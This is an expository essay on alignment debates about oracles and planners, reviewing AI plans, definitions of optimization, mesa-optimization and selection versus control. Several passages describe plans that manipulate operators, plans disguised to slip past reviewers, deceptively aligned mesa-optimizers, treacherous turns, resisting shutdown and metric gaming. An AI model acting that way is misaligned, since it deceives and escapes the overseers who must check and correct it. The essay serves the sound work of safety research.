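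Ngo distinguished solving intellectual problems from achieving outcomes in the world. He thought people could build AI that understands the world much better than they do but is much less agentic, meaning it would lack large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for long. He saw humans as a misleading example because their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and gained from having power over others. Genes also pass on so little knowledge that each person has to learn most things afresh, which favours general learners. A network trained on mathematics or science faces much less of this pressure.

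Yudkowsky replied that every AI output has effects in the world. If a powerful system with the wrong aims can start dangerous chains of events through its outputs, calling its task "intellectual" doesn't make it safer. Google Maps' outputs also affect the world, so having effects doesn't by itself show that answering questions is dangerous. He added that the danger comes when solving a problem requires powerful thinking about a subject in which harmful strategies are easy to find.

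He also doubted that training would keep the two abilities apart. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars very well. Someone could in principle build one that can't drive blue cars, but the first good driver of red cars that training produces will probably drive blue cars too. Hard problems contain many subproblems, and he expected training to produce general methods for solving all of them before it produced a separate solution for each. In his account, evolution favoured people who could chip stone handaxes and outwit each other, and the same abilities later produced nuclear power.

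Ngo then asked about a planner that never deals with its own situation. People describe a situation and a goal, and it writes a plan for getting from one to the other. The situation can be imaginary. For example, someone might ask how a company in an invented country could gain control of the world's lithium. Ngo argued that in such cases the planner reasons about consequences without trying to bring any about.

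Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent design and said that it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He gave several reasons why the danger would remain:

- Training a system on imaginary problems might not produce one that cares only about imaginary problems.
- A plan that would kill or manipulate its operators in the imaginary case might do the same to the real people who read it.
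- If someone describes the real world to the planner, it produces plans for the real world, with no change to its internal workings.

In the lithium example, a user would only have to replace the invented company with a real one. Soares suggested that listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that the two differ, but thought the difference amounted to one line of code, like the last line of the airport planner.

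Ngo's planner resembles one scored on how well its plan would work if followed, so persuading readers to follow the plan wouldn't raise its score. The plan itself can still be harmful. The lithium plan, for example, could include deceiving regulators, because that would help it succeed if someone carried it out.

Ngo next asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing microscopic machines would be lethal even if it spent only 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators, and that a system that chooses outputs for their results has no internal boundary between the parts people like and the parts they don't. Ngo had not claimed a sharp boundary, but he thought the proportions could still differ a great deal, for instance in a system that may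 output only a short, general description of its plan. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on how hard the plan was to find, and that a one-line program that prints "go save the world" is perfectly safe but useless.

### Plans that keep themselves on course

Soares later summarised part of Yudkowsky's view as the claim that the consequentialism is in the plan, not in the thinking that produced it. He imagined a plan for founding a technology company that makes the founder rich almost every time someone follows it. Markets change and rivals respond, so the plan can succeed that reliably only if it corrects for whatever gets in the way. It might, for instance, contain superhumanly good methods for finding competitors' psychological weak points. Such a plan would be alarming even if it came from a system with no objectives.

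Strong plans pose a safety problem because people who try to stop a plan are also obstacles to it. Soares compared a strong plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and redirects itself around mirrors. People want such a laser to overcome every obstacle except their own attempts to switch it off or point it elsewhere, and he thought this combination was unnatural.

Written instructions are easier to stop than this comparison implies, since the person following them can simply stop. The comparison fits better when the plan sets up something that keeps going by itself. In a comment on the *Goal Directedness* dialogue, Soares argued that plans for large, unpredictable tasks usually have to set up something like this. A biologist can't write down in advance how to respond to every possible result of every experiment. The instruction "do some science and digest the actual results" is far shorter,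 but a plan that includes it needs a reasoner to carry it out.

Chess shows how quickly a fixed plan becomes useless. One commenter used records of past games to estimate how often Magnus Carlsen, or players in general, would give the expected replies in one opening. The chances for the first six moves were 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%, so a prepared script has about a 20% chance of still applying after six moves. The commenter estimated that a typical game lasts about 30 moves.

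Soares concluded that an oracle facing such a task can do one of four things: fail to find a plan, run out of time or memory, propose a plan that includes a reasoner, or ask for new observations and recommend one step at a time. The first two results are useless. In the third case, people have to make sure that the reasoner is safe, and in the fourth, that the oracle is. Soares wasn't certain that curing cancer is such a task, because fast trial and error might be enough.

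### Chess, theorems and cancer

Ngo objected that Wentworth's argument keeps the same structure when "cure cancer" is replaced with other tasks. His examples were beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing anything, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Wentworth therefore needs to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

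Some commenters replied that the danger depends on how hard the task is. One argued that any AI that can do a hard enough task can also think of ways to betray its makers, because outwitting business competitors is close to outwitting people in general. Ngo asked why the danger should start at that level of difficulty and not at half that level or ten times it, and nobody gave him a threshold.

Other replies argued that the danger depends on how far a task is entangled with the world. A chess program searches only legal moves, so none of its plans can involve anything off the board. A planner that knows about the outside world and must ensure a win might suggest drugging the opposing grandmaster, or hinting that it knows about his affair. Proofs and some chemistry problems are as isolated from the world as chess moves. One commenter described trying every arrangement of about 100 atoms in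 a simulated vacuum to find the smallest working logic gate. This would take an absurd amount of computing power, but nothing in the search would favour an arrangement that affects people.

Entanglement is the better answer because it explains why a very hard search can be harmless. It also changes Wentworth's conclusion. If designers can confine a search to chemical structures and test those structures in a simulation, they may get useful help with cancer from a system that never considers plans involving people. The argument is strongest for requests such as "cure cancer by any means", where the plan can use anything in the world.

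Two essays disagree about whether the chess program wants something. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that a program that wins however its opponent moves is steering the board towards checkmate as though that were its goal, and that harder long-term tasks differ only in degree. *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that the program doesn't react when its opponent makes an illegal move and doesn't seek out more games to win. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the program steers very effectively but only within the game. That limit is why its planning skill has not made it dangerous.

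Several commenters replied to Ngo that a powerful enough AI would be dangerous even if someone asked it only to win at chess. He agreed, but his question was how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. If the first system that can make important scientific discoveries is much better at science than at gaining power, people could use it before anyone builds a more dangerous one.

In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky had already treated mathematics as a special case. He thought someone could plausibly build a non-agentic, superhuman prover of formal theorems, perhaps with an outer search program like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. He said that science is more dangerous because people have to understand and judge the results, the system has to model the real world, and it may have to design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects.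 Analysing data from a particle collider that the AI neither built nor ran would fall in between. But he couldn't think of any way to use theorem proving or this kind of data analysis to prevent a catastrophe from more advanced AI.

Olympiad mathematics is a small test of whether specialised or general AI systems come first, and there a specialised system reached medal standard shortly before general ones did. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and together with a separate geometry program it reached silver-medal standard. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard on a new set of problems, writing their proofs in ordinary mathematical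 prose.

This order fits Ngo's hope that narrow systems will do impressive work early. It is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he had made an exception for formal proof. The quick arrival of general models should worry anyone who plans to rely on narrow ones, because a general model that can prove theorems can also write software and give advice about people. We can't infer from this what would happen with cancer, because no program can check a proposed treatment the way Lean checks a proof.

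### Can people check the plans?

An obvious response to Wentworth is to read the oracle's plans and throw out the harmful ones. How well this works depends partly on why a plan is harmful. Suppose a town asks for the cheapest way to clear weeds from a lake, and the planner recommends a chemical that would also poison the drinking water. The planner's objective may not include drinking water. In that case the harm is a side effect, and an engineer who asks about the water supply will get a truthful answer, so the risk is that nobody thinks to ask.

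A plan can also be a disguised trap, where the system chose the plan or its description to get harmful content past the reviewers. Asking about side effects is then much less useful, because the answer may be part of the disguise. Independent tests of the treatment would still help, unless the planner had foreseen them too. The if-shown score encourages disguise, and training a planner to produce plans that reviewers approve of can do the same. In the dialogue, Raemon worries that an oracle trained to give reasonable-seeming plans might learn to hide the harm.

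Commenters on the dialogue argued about whether it matters to reviewers that good plans are rare. One said that picking out a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits of information and a one-in-ten-billion plan only about 33, which didn't seem to them a fundamental obstacle. Another replied that if one plan in a hundred million is good and each takes ten hours to judge, finding a good one by sampling would take about 100,000 years.

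The first commenter proposed guided rather than blind sampling. In earlier research, people trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly choosing which of two attempts looked more like one. The robot could improve before it ever succeeded, and a second network learned to imitate the human judgments so that people didn't have to watch every attempt. Something similar might work for plans, although a bad plan, unlike a failed backflip, may look no worse than a good one.

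Errors in the review matter more as harmful plans become more common. Suppose that reviewers wrongly approve one harmful plan in a million. If the planner produces 100 harmful plans for every good one, about 10,000 good plans pass for every harmful one, so the review works very well. But the same review is worthless if the planner produces 10<sup>50</sup> harmful plans for every good one, because 10<sup>44</sup> harmful plans then pass for every good one. Nine independent reviews of the same quality would fix this. But reviewers who share a blind spot aren't independent, and adding more of them doesn't help catch a side effect that none of them has heard of.

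Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, drew a more hopeful conclusion when he and Yudkowsky discussed the earlier conversation in November 2021. He argued that if a system only states its plans, a plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads. He thought this raised the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal, but didn't solve it. The increase might be enough, he thought, for people to use AI to remove the wider danger first.

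Yudkowsky thought that having people carry out an AI's plans would not make them significantly safer if the plans were meant to be powerful enough to save the world. He gave the example of an AI that designs microscopic machinery and outputs megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms. People could carry out every instruction themselves, but nobody could check what all of them were for.

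## Is an optimizer defined by its effects or by its inner workings?

Yudkowsky's warnings about powerful plans assume that some processes are much better than others at producing outcomes that would rarely happen by luck. He had already proposed a way to quantify this ability in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His method considers only results, not what happened inside the system that produced them. Other researchers wanted "optimizer" to describe a system's inner workings. The choice matters for safety because a record of a system's effects is enough for some predictions about it, but others seem to require knowing how it works.

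### Counting bits

Yudkowsky's method needs a set of possible outcomes, a ranking of them, and a baseline, which states how likely each outcome would be if nothing were optimizing. The optimization power of an outcome *x* is then

OP(*x*) = −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(an outcome ranked at least as high as *x*)

where *P* is the probability under the baseline. If all outcomes are equally likely, *P* is simply the share of outcomes that rank as high as *x* or higher. Each time that share halves, the power goes up by one bit.

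Suppose a friend drives a visitor through a city and turns left or right at each of ten junctions. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible routes. Each ends in a different place, and the visitor ranks the places by how close they are to the airport. If the friend reaches the airport, only 1 outcome in 1,024 is that good, so the drive shows 10 bits of optimization power. If the friend reaches the fourth-closest place, 4 outcomes in 1,024 are at least that good, so the drive shows 8 bits.

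These figures assume a baseline driver who turns at random. If the baseline driver instead followed signs to the airport and read each one correctly 90% of the time, that driver would arrive with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the friend's success would show only about 1.5 bits.

Changing the ranking has just as large an effect. If the visitor would be equally happy with any of the 64 places within walking distance of the terminal, reaching one of them shows 4 bits of optimization. If the visitor wanted to go to the beach, and the airport is the 512th-closest place to it, driving to the airport shows 1 bit.

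Someone who chose the ranking afterwards could credit any drive with 10 bits by putting its destination first. To prevent this, Yudkowsky calls something an optimizer only when doing so helps to predict it. Describing what the system wants and how capable it is must shorten the full description of what happens, and no simpler description may work as well. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to say that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as well. He admits that this makes the label depend on what the observer knows.

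A commenter on the essay pointed out that a high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. Suppose any optimizer present would score at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence *against* an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

### Armstrong's criticisms

Stuart Armstrong wanted a measure that would show which AI systems people should fear. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), he argued that a system isn't frightening just because it gains many extra bits by finding a barely better solution. In the driving example, the 32 closest places might all be within a minute's walk of the terminal. A driver who reaches the closest scores 10 bits and one who reaches the 32nd closest scores 5, but the passenger hardly notices the difference.

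Armstrong traced the problem to the use of a ranking instead of utilities. With eight equally likely outcomes, reaching the best one scores 3 bits, the second-best 2 bits and the fourth-best 1 bit. An even chance of the best or the fourth-best therefore averages 2 bits, the same as a guarantee of the second-best. If the best outcome is worth ten trillion and the others are worth six or less, the gamble is far better than the guarantee. If the second-best is also worth almost ten trillion, the guarantee is far better. Both options score 2 bits in either case because the ranking of outcomes is the same.

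He also discussed a case in which the score rises although the task gets no harder. A program whose goal is to print the smallest possible number will print 0. This scores about 33 bits if the printer is limited to ten digits and about 66 if it is limited to twenty, only because the program could have printed more numbers larger than 0. A very ambitious goal can lower the score. A system that aims to write a brilliant sonnet scores higher than an otherwise identical system that aims to write one in the Andromeda galaxy and fails, yet Armstrong thought the system with the unreachable goal was plausibly more dangerous.

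He had more trouble with the baseline than with any of this. It describes a world without the system, but the outcome the system achieves includes the system itself, so comparing the two requires deciding which differences to ignore. This is easy for ten turns of a steering wheel but much harder for an AI that changes its surroundings in thousands of ways.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews attempts to bring utilities into the formula. One version replaces the share of outcomes with a share of expected utility, measured upwards from the worst outcome. Its results depend on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. Another version, based on work by Wentworth, converts utility directly into bits, so doubling every utility doubles the number of bits, even though utilities have no natural unit. The essay offers no measure that avoids both problems.

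Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems. His measure still works for comparing two drivers on the same streets with the same destination, but it doesn't give a single scale of danger for both a driver and a sonnet writer.

### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) also defines optimization by its effects, but its criterion is robustness rather than improbability. It defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad set of arrangements, called the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, and that continues to do so even if disturbed along the way.

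He illustrates this with a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next step starts correcting the new number, and the program still ends at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable it was using.

A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system. It will roll to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it on the way down, but a fence across the slope would stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence, so the ball and robot together withstand many more kinds of disturbance. The robot also adds new weaknesses, since a cut wire or a single wrong bit in its memory could disable it.

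A tree fits the definition too. The target is any arrangement of the local atoms that includes a fully grown tree, and the basin includes a seed, a sapling and a stump. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but doesn't stop it from growing to full size. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

Flint always examines the whole system, so he doesn't need to separate an agent from its environment. In the valley, he follows the robot, the ball and the ground together and looks at where they end up. An observer can still pick out the robot as the part that does the optimizing, but nobody can pick out such a part in the tree, because its DNA is in every cell and needs the cell's machinery to have any effect. Natural selection explains where the tree came from but isn't what makes this particular tree grow. A definition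 that required a separate optimizer would have to exclude the tree or posit an optimizer for it.

Flint also distinguishes systems by how easily a tiny change can give them a new target, a property he calls retargetability. Flipping a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point just as skilfully. No comparably small change would make a ball rolling by itself end up somewhere else, and giving the tree differently shaped leaves would mean altering the DNA in all its cells. Retargetability is a reason to worry more about robots than trees, because a small mistake can give a capable robot the wrong target.

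A reviewer of the essay objected that Flint had renamed the attractor, a standard idea in mathematics, and left out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Under Flint's definition, by contrast, the risks from optimization would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies from AI. The reviewer also noted that Flint's example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent was a tree, and that he gave no AI example.

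Flint also sets no threshold for how small the target has to be. If it contained all but one of the arrangements in the basin, reaching it would hardly be an achievement. He excludes the universe's drift towards disorder for this reason, since almost all arrangements are already disordered. He also needs a way to measure the sizes of the target and the basin, and this choice resembles Yudkowsky's choice of a baseline.

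Later restatements keep the emphasis on effects. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki entry, treats optimization as movement up an ordering of a system's states. In the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, someone asks whether there is an accepted threshold for counting as an optimizer. The reply is that the exact definition is still an open research question, but a system is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches the same target from different starting points and despite obstacles. By this standard, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which always tries to win, is more of an optimizer than a base language model, which has learned only to continue text and can do something completely different when given a new prompt.

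### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan wanted a definition that people could apply without running the system. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), he worried that people would train a neural network to act in the world without realising that it had become an optimizer. Ideally, they could tell this from the algorithm before deploying it.

Filan used a bottle cap to argue against the idea that a system optimizes whatever would score much lower if the system were absent or did something random. Without the cap, the water in a bottle would spill or slowly evaporate, so the idea implies that the cap optimizes for keeping the water in. Filan thought this was clearly wrong, because the cap is a rigid object and whoever designed it did the optimizing. He credits the example to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher.

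Filan conceded that Yudkowsky's definition excludes the bottle cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "an optimizer". He therefore added the example of his liver, which is much harder to describe. He would die and earn nothing without it, but it would be odd to say that it is optimizing his bank balance.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the same test also misses real optimizers. A gardener might keep a greenhouse at twenty degrees by hand, with an automatic heater ready to take over if the gardener leaves. The greenhouse would be just as warm without the gardener, even though the gardener is working to control its temperature.

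These examples show that an optimizer can't be defined just by comparing what happens with and without it, but they don't show that every definition based on effects will fail. Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the target is no smaller than the basin. The water only stays where it is, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. A commenter on Filan's essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would withstand more attempts to remove it than an ordinary cap would, which is also a difference in effects. As for the liver, Flint says that a person earning money is part of an optimizing system, but that asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

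Filan's practical argument for defining optimizers by their inner workings is stronger than his counterexamples. To apply Flint's definition, someone has to disturb a running system and watch what happens, or already understand it well enough to predict the result. The definition is therefore little help to anyone deciding whether the system is safe to run. Filan wrote in a later review of his essay that he knew of no definition that would let people identify an optimizer from its mechanism.

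### Search inside a trained system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) contains the best-known attempt to define an optimizer by its inner workings. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper uses a bottle cap as an example of something that isn't an optimizer, because the cap keeps water in the bottle without doing any search. A route planner fits the definition. An image classifier generally doesn't, even though its training optimized it to make few errors.

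Training also counts as optimization. It usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve the network's score. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its scoring rule the base objective. If the trained network performs its own search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the standard it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) The mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, not a smaller agent inside it.

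Programmers write the base objective, but training determines the mesa-objective, and the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, an agent whose mesa-objective is to reach something red would earn the same score as one whose mesa-objective is to reach a door. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent with the intended objective would go to a blue door, while the other would navigate just as skilfully to a red object.

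This second outcome is called pseudo-alignment. It is more dangerous than ordinary incompetence because a pseudo-aligned agent keeps its abilities and uses them for something nobody intended, whereas an agent that gets lost in new mazes achieves little. The inner alignment problem is making the mesa-objective match the base objective. It is separate from the outer alignment problem, which is choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want.

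Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but it produced human brains that pursue other things, and some people choose not to have children. They say the analogy doesn't hold up under close scrutiny and use it mainly to explain the concepts.

Training might produce a mesa-optimizer because search is useful. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), part of the same work, notes that the best chess, Go and shogi programs at the time relied on hand-coded search. A network trained to play chess well without hand-coded search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search itself.

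One of the paper's co-authors later explained why the group had chosen a definition based on search. In a very different situation, a system that searches should still pick outputs that score well on its objective, whereas a system without search seems more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had fairly low confidence in this argument, and would have preferred a purely behavioural definition because behaviour does the damage, but the group could not find one.

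The definition has met several objections:

- Humans may not satisfy it, since there is presumably no part of the brain that stores an explicit objective for the rest to maximise.
- A system can pursue the wrong thing without any search. In a game where keys open chests, a small network that only reacts to what it sees can learn to go to the nearest key, even if the designers cared about the chests.
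- It isn't clear what counts as search. If any way of solving a problem counts, a table of stored answers does too. If the term covers only programs that list possible actions and evaluate their consequences, it may exclude efficient methods that are just as capable.
- Gradient descent will minimise whatever function someone gives it. One critic concluded that it has no objective of its own and so fails the definition, although the paper treats it as a standard example. Another reader replied that anything searching for a high score is an optimizer for as long as it does so.

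Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this in a footnote. Their real concern is a system that consistently pushes towards an unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce this, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

*Thoughts on dangerous learned optimization* makes a related distinction between optimizing for a goal and running a search as one step in a task. A translation program might search for the best word without optimizing for any goal beyond the sentence. The essay tentatively suggests that only optimizing for a goal is dangerous, but its author is unsure whether the distinction is real.

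### Internal and external optimization

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi uses "internal optimization" for search inside a system, as in the 2019 paper, and "external optimization" for Flint's reliable movement towards a target. He thinks that internal optimization is a special case of external optimization. A tree fits this view, since it optimizes externally without any internal search. The view would be wrong if a system could search internally without reliably moving towards a target.

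Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), thinks a system can be an optimizer internally without steering the world. In *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), he considers a linear program solver, which finds the best values for a set of quantities within given constraints, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough vitamins. If someone connected its output to a robot's controls in an arbitrary way, we would have no reason to expect the robot to push the world in any particular direction.

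Skalse's example of the reverse case is a simple learning agent that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The agent learns to steer its environment reliably, but he says it runs no internal optimization algorithm. This is debatable, because the agent picks the action with the highest entry in the table, which could count as a very small search.

In cases like the solver, Shimi treats the computer itself as the system. The program reliably brings the computer's memory to a state that contains the solution, which is a target in Flint's sense. But some programs solve a problem in a single algebraic step, so there is no running guess to disturb. A commenter pointed out that a search also relies on a world model. If a route planner's map is wrong, the program will still reliably find the best route on the map, but the driver may never reach the airport. Internal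 optimization is therefore a special case of external optimization only if changes in the computer's own memory count as effects.

| System | Does it reliably reach a target? | Does it search internally? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, against a few kinds of disturbance | No |
| Thermostat, heater and room | Yes | No |
| Tree | Yes | No |
| Bottle cap and water | No | No |
| Robot that plans how to move a ball | Yes | Yes |
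| Linear program solver connected to a robot arbitrarily | Only within its own memory | Yes |

### Which predictions depend on which definition?

Evidence of external optimization is enough to predict that a system will overcome obstacles. Suppose a warehouse robot continues to deliver boxes to the loading bay after engineers block aisles, move shelves and dim the lights. The engineers can expect it to cope with one more blocked aisle, whether it plans each route or follows a long list of rules. Similarly, if a system had got around five different attempts to switch it off, there would be reason to worry about a sixth even without knowing how the system works. However, the prediction is less reliable if the system has been tested against only a narrow range of obstacles.

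Predicting how a system will behave in an unfamiliar situation seems to require knowing more than its effects so far. In the maze example, the agent that seeks doors and the agent that seeks red things behave identically in every training maze, so engineers can't distinguish them using records of that training. A test with blue doors would distinguish them, but the engineers have to think of it, and a more complex system could have picked up on thousands of other coincidences in its training. Someone who could read the agent's objective wouldn't need to guess which test to run. Knowing only that the agent searches wouldn't be enough, because both agents might search in the same way.

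Deception makes behaviour even less informative. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer that understands the base objective and pursues it during training only as a means to some other end. Its wrong objective would lead it to do well in training, so a good training record wouldn't reassure anyone who suspected deception.

In reply to Skalse, Hubinger said that pseudo-alignment requires only a search with the wrong objective, while deceptive alignment probably also requires a system that optimizes its environment. For example, a route planner whose objective wrongly favours motorways will choose bad routes, but it has no reason to hide this from its programmers.

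Skalse thinks some well-known safety arguments move from one kind of optimizer to the other without explanation. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines software whose plan for finding a solution includes acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt it. Skalse agrees that powerful software might manage its own calculations very well, but he sees no reason to conclude that it would therefore start to act on the outside world. A program that solves equations quickly is different from one that also tries to stop people from turning it off, and the first might even be better at solving equations.

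Commenters suggested how the gap might close. The software might search for the program that will produce an answer soonest, predicting this from everything that would happen when each program runs. It might then choose a program that breaks into a bank account and orders faster hardware. If the software instead rates programs by a fixed formula for the number of steps they need, ordering hardware doesn't improve the rating. The danger depends on what the score includes, as it does for a planner that scores its reports by their effect on the reader.

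Hubinger agreed that a pure problem-solver generally won't turn itself into a system that optimizes the world, but he pointed out that gradient descent can make the change from outside. He thought it very likely that training would often first produce a network that only solves problems, and later turn it into one that acts on its environment.

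## How does comparing options differ from steering the world?

People call both linear program solvers and thermostats optimizers, although the solver only compares options and the thermostat only steers the temperature of a room. Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word covers two clusters, which he called selection and control. "Control" comes from control theory, the engineering of systems such as thermostats and autopilots, and does not refer to human oversight of AI. Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally, a definition that covers only selection. He explained the two clusters through examples and admitted that he had no formal definition of either.

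### A delivery route and a missile

His example of selection is simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. Suppose a program has to put a van's ten deliveries in the shortest order. It starts with a random order, measures the total distance, swaps two stops and measures again. If the new order is shorter, the program keeps it. If the new order is *d* kilometres longer, the program still keeps it with probability

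e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>

where *T* is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. At a temperature of 4, it accepts a swap that adds 2 kilometres about 61% of the time, which helps it escape from orders that no single swap can improve. At a temperature of 0.5, it accepts the same swap about 2% of the time. When the temperature is close to zero, the program stops and outputs one order.

His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. A sensor detects which way the target has moved, the fins turn the missile towards it, and the sensor takes another reading. The missile can't fly ten paths and keep the best one.

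The annealing program gets an exact length for every delivery order it tries. The missile gets only partial information on the way, and by the time it hits or misses, it can no longer change course. Trying a bad delivery order takes a moment of computing and doesn't affect the other orders, but a missile that turns the wrong way may no longer be able to reach its target.

They also differ in what counts as a possibility. The annealing program could construct and measure any delivery order, whereas the missile flew only one of its possible paths. This makes Yudkowsky's bits of optimization much easier to count for selection. Ten deliveries have 3,628,800 possible orders, so finding the single shortest one amounts to about 22 bits. For the missile, an observer has to supply the baseline, such as flying straight, and perhaps the objective too.

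### Where does agent-like behaviour begin?

Demski goes through a series of cases, starting with the bottle cap from the earlier debate about optimizers.

| Case | Does it sense and correct? | Does it store an explicit target? | Does it search internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, the temperature setting | No |
| Plant | Yes, in many ways at once | Not that anyone can see | No |
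| Guided missile | Yes | Yes, with a simple world model | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes, after each reply | Yes | Yes |

Under a definition based on internal search, the cutoff in the table falls just above the chess program. This excludes a missile that tracks its target, predicts the target's position and calculates a course to meet it, as long as the missile uses a formula instead of comparing courses. (Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work.) Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere above that cutoff, though he doesn't say exactly where. A plant, for instance, achieves complicated goals in a complicated environment. He suggests that someone might invent a measure of "control power" on which bottle caps would score very low and things with elaborate feedback loops would score high, whether or not they search.

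The chess program belongs to both clusters. Playing a real game is control because every move counts, but the program picks each move by searching a tree of possible moves. Demski says search is the best way people know to build a very powerful controller.

Demski expects systems that search to fail differently from those that don't. A system that plans by searching could plan a treacherous turn, behaving well until it can safely stop obeying. A controller that doesn't search could be just as badly misaligned, but it wouldn't plan a betrayal. Suppose training produces a controller that keeps a hospital's recorded waiting times short by delaying patients' registration. If staff forbid one kind of delay, the controller may shift to another, much as a thermostat turns up the heating when someone opens a window. Patients would suffer even though the system doesn't represent the staff as opponents.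 Demski cautioned that nobody yet understood learned optimizers well enough to make such predictions confidently.

### Three attempts at a sharper definition

Demski tried turning each of the main differences between annealing and the missile into a definition.

Selection doesn't require exact evaluation of options. Game-tree search can't evaluate a chess move exactly, because that would mean following every continuation to the end of the game. It relies on rough scores for positions a few moves ahead, and Demski still considers it selection. Perfect feedback also doesn't turn control into selection, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Exact evaluation may seem to be the dividing line because a program can check every option and output the best if evaluation takes little enough computation. If evaluation takes an infeasible amount, the program has to produce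 one option without evaluating it first, which is a control problem.

**Independent choices.** Defining selection as optimization in which earlier choices don't affect how good later ones are would wrongly include the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about slot machines with unknown odds. Each machine's odds stay the same whatever the gambler has tried, so the problem fits the definition. But every pull costs or wins real money. Suppose the gambler knows that one machine pays out half the time and spends ten pulls testing another, which turns out to pay out 20% of the time. On average, the gambler wins three fewer times than if they had used the first machine for those pulls. Because the gambler has to balance learning about the machines against using the best one found so far, Demski counts the bandit as control.

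**Offline or online.** An offline process can try millions of useless candidates as long as it ends with a good one, while an online process has to perform acceptably throughout. Few companies would train a neural network by gradient descent while it was serving customers, because gradient descent can make a network much worse before it improves. Demski thinks this is the best of the three definitions. It also helps him explain a mismatch in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Researchers originally had online learning in mind, but people often use the method offline to produce a finished agent. He was therefore less surprised when simpler search methods beat reinforcement learning on some problems.

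Evolution is a counterexample to the idea that selection always happens offline. Demski is sure that evolution is selection, because it produces many genomes and keeps those whose carriers reproduce. But it looks more like an online process, since it has no final output and each generation has to survive in whatever conditions it meets.

### Each process can contain the other

A robot that plans its route through a building is a controller with a search inside it. The search succeeds if it finds the plan that scores highest in the robot's world model, but the robot succeeds only if the plan works in the building. Because of the optimizer's curse, searching harder can make the chosen plan look better in the model without making it work better in the building. Demski compares the two standards to a map and its territory, and he suspects that people who mix up selection and control are confusing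 the map with the territory.

Selection also produces controllers. Evolution produced plants, and engineers often train a robot's controller in a simulation, where thousands of failures cost little.

A clever search, in turn, contains a controller that decides which candidate to test next. Suppose researchers are looking for a strong alloy and each test takes a week. They can't get a wasted week back, so a program might model how strong the untested alloys are likely to be, then search that model for the most informative test. The controller that chooses tests for the alloy search then contains a search of its own.

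Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be kinds of analysis rather than kinds of system. Viewed from the inside, a neural network's training is a process that tries out options and scores them. People can also view it from the outside and ask how well the one finished network does in the real world, which treats training as if it had only one attempt. A chess program needs both views. Demski says he remains somewhat confused about the issue.

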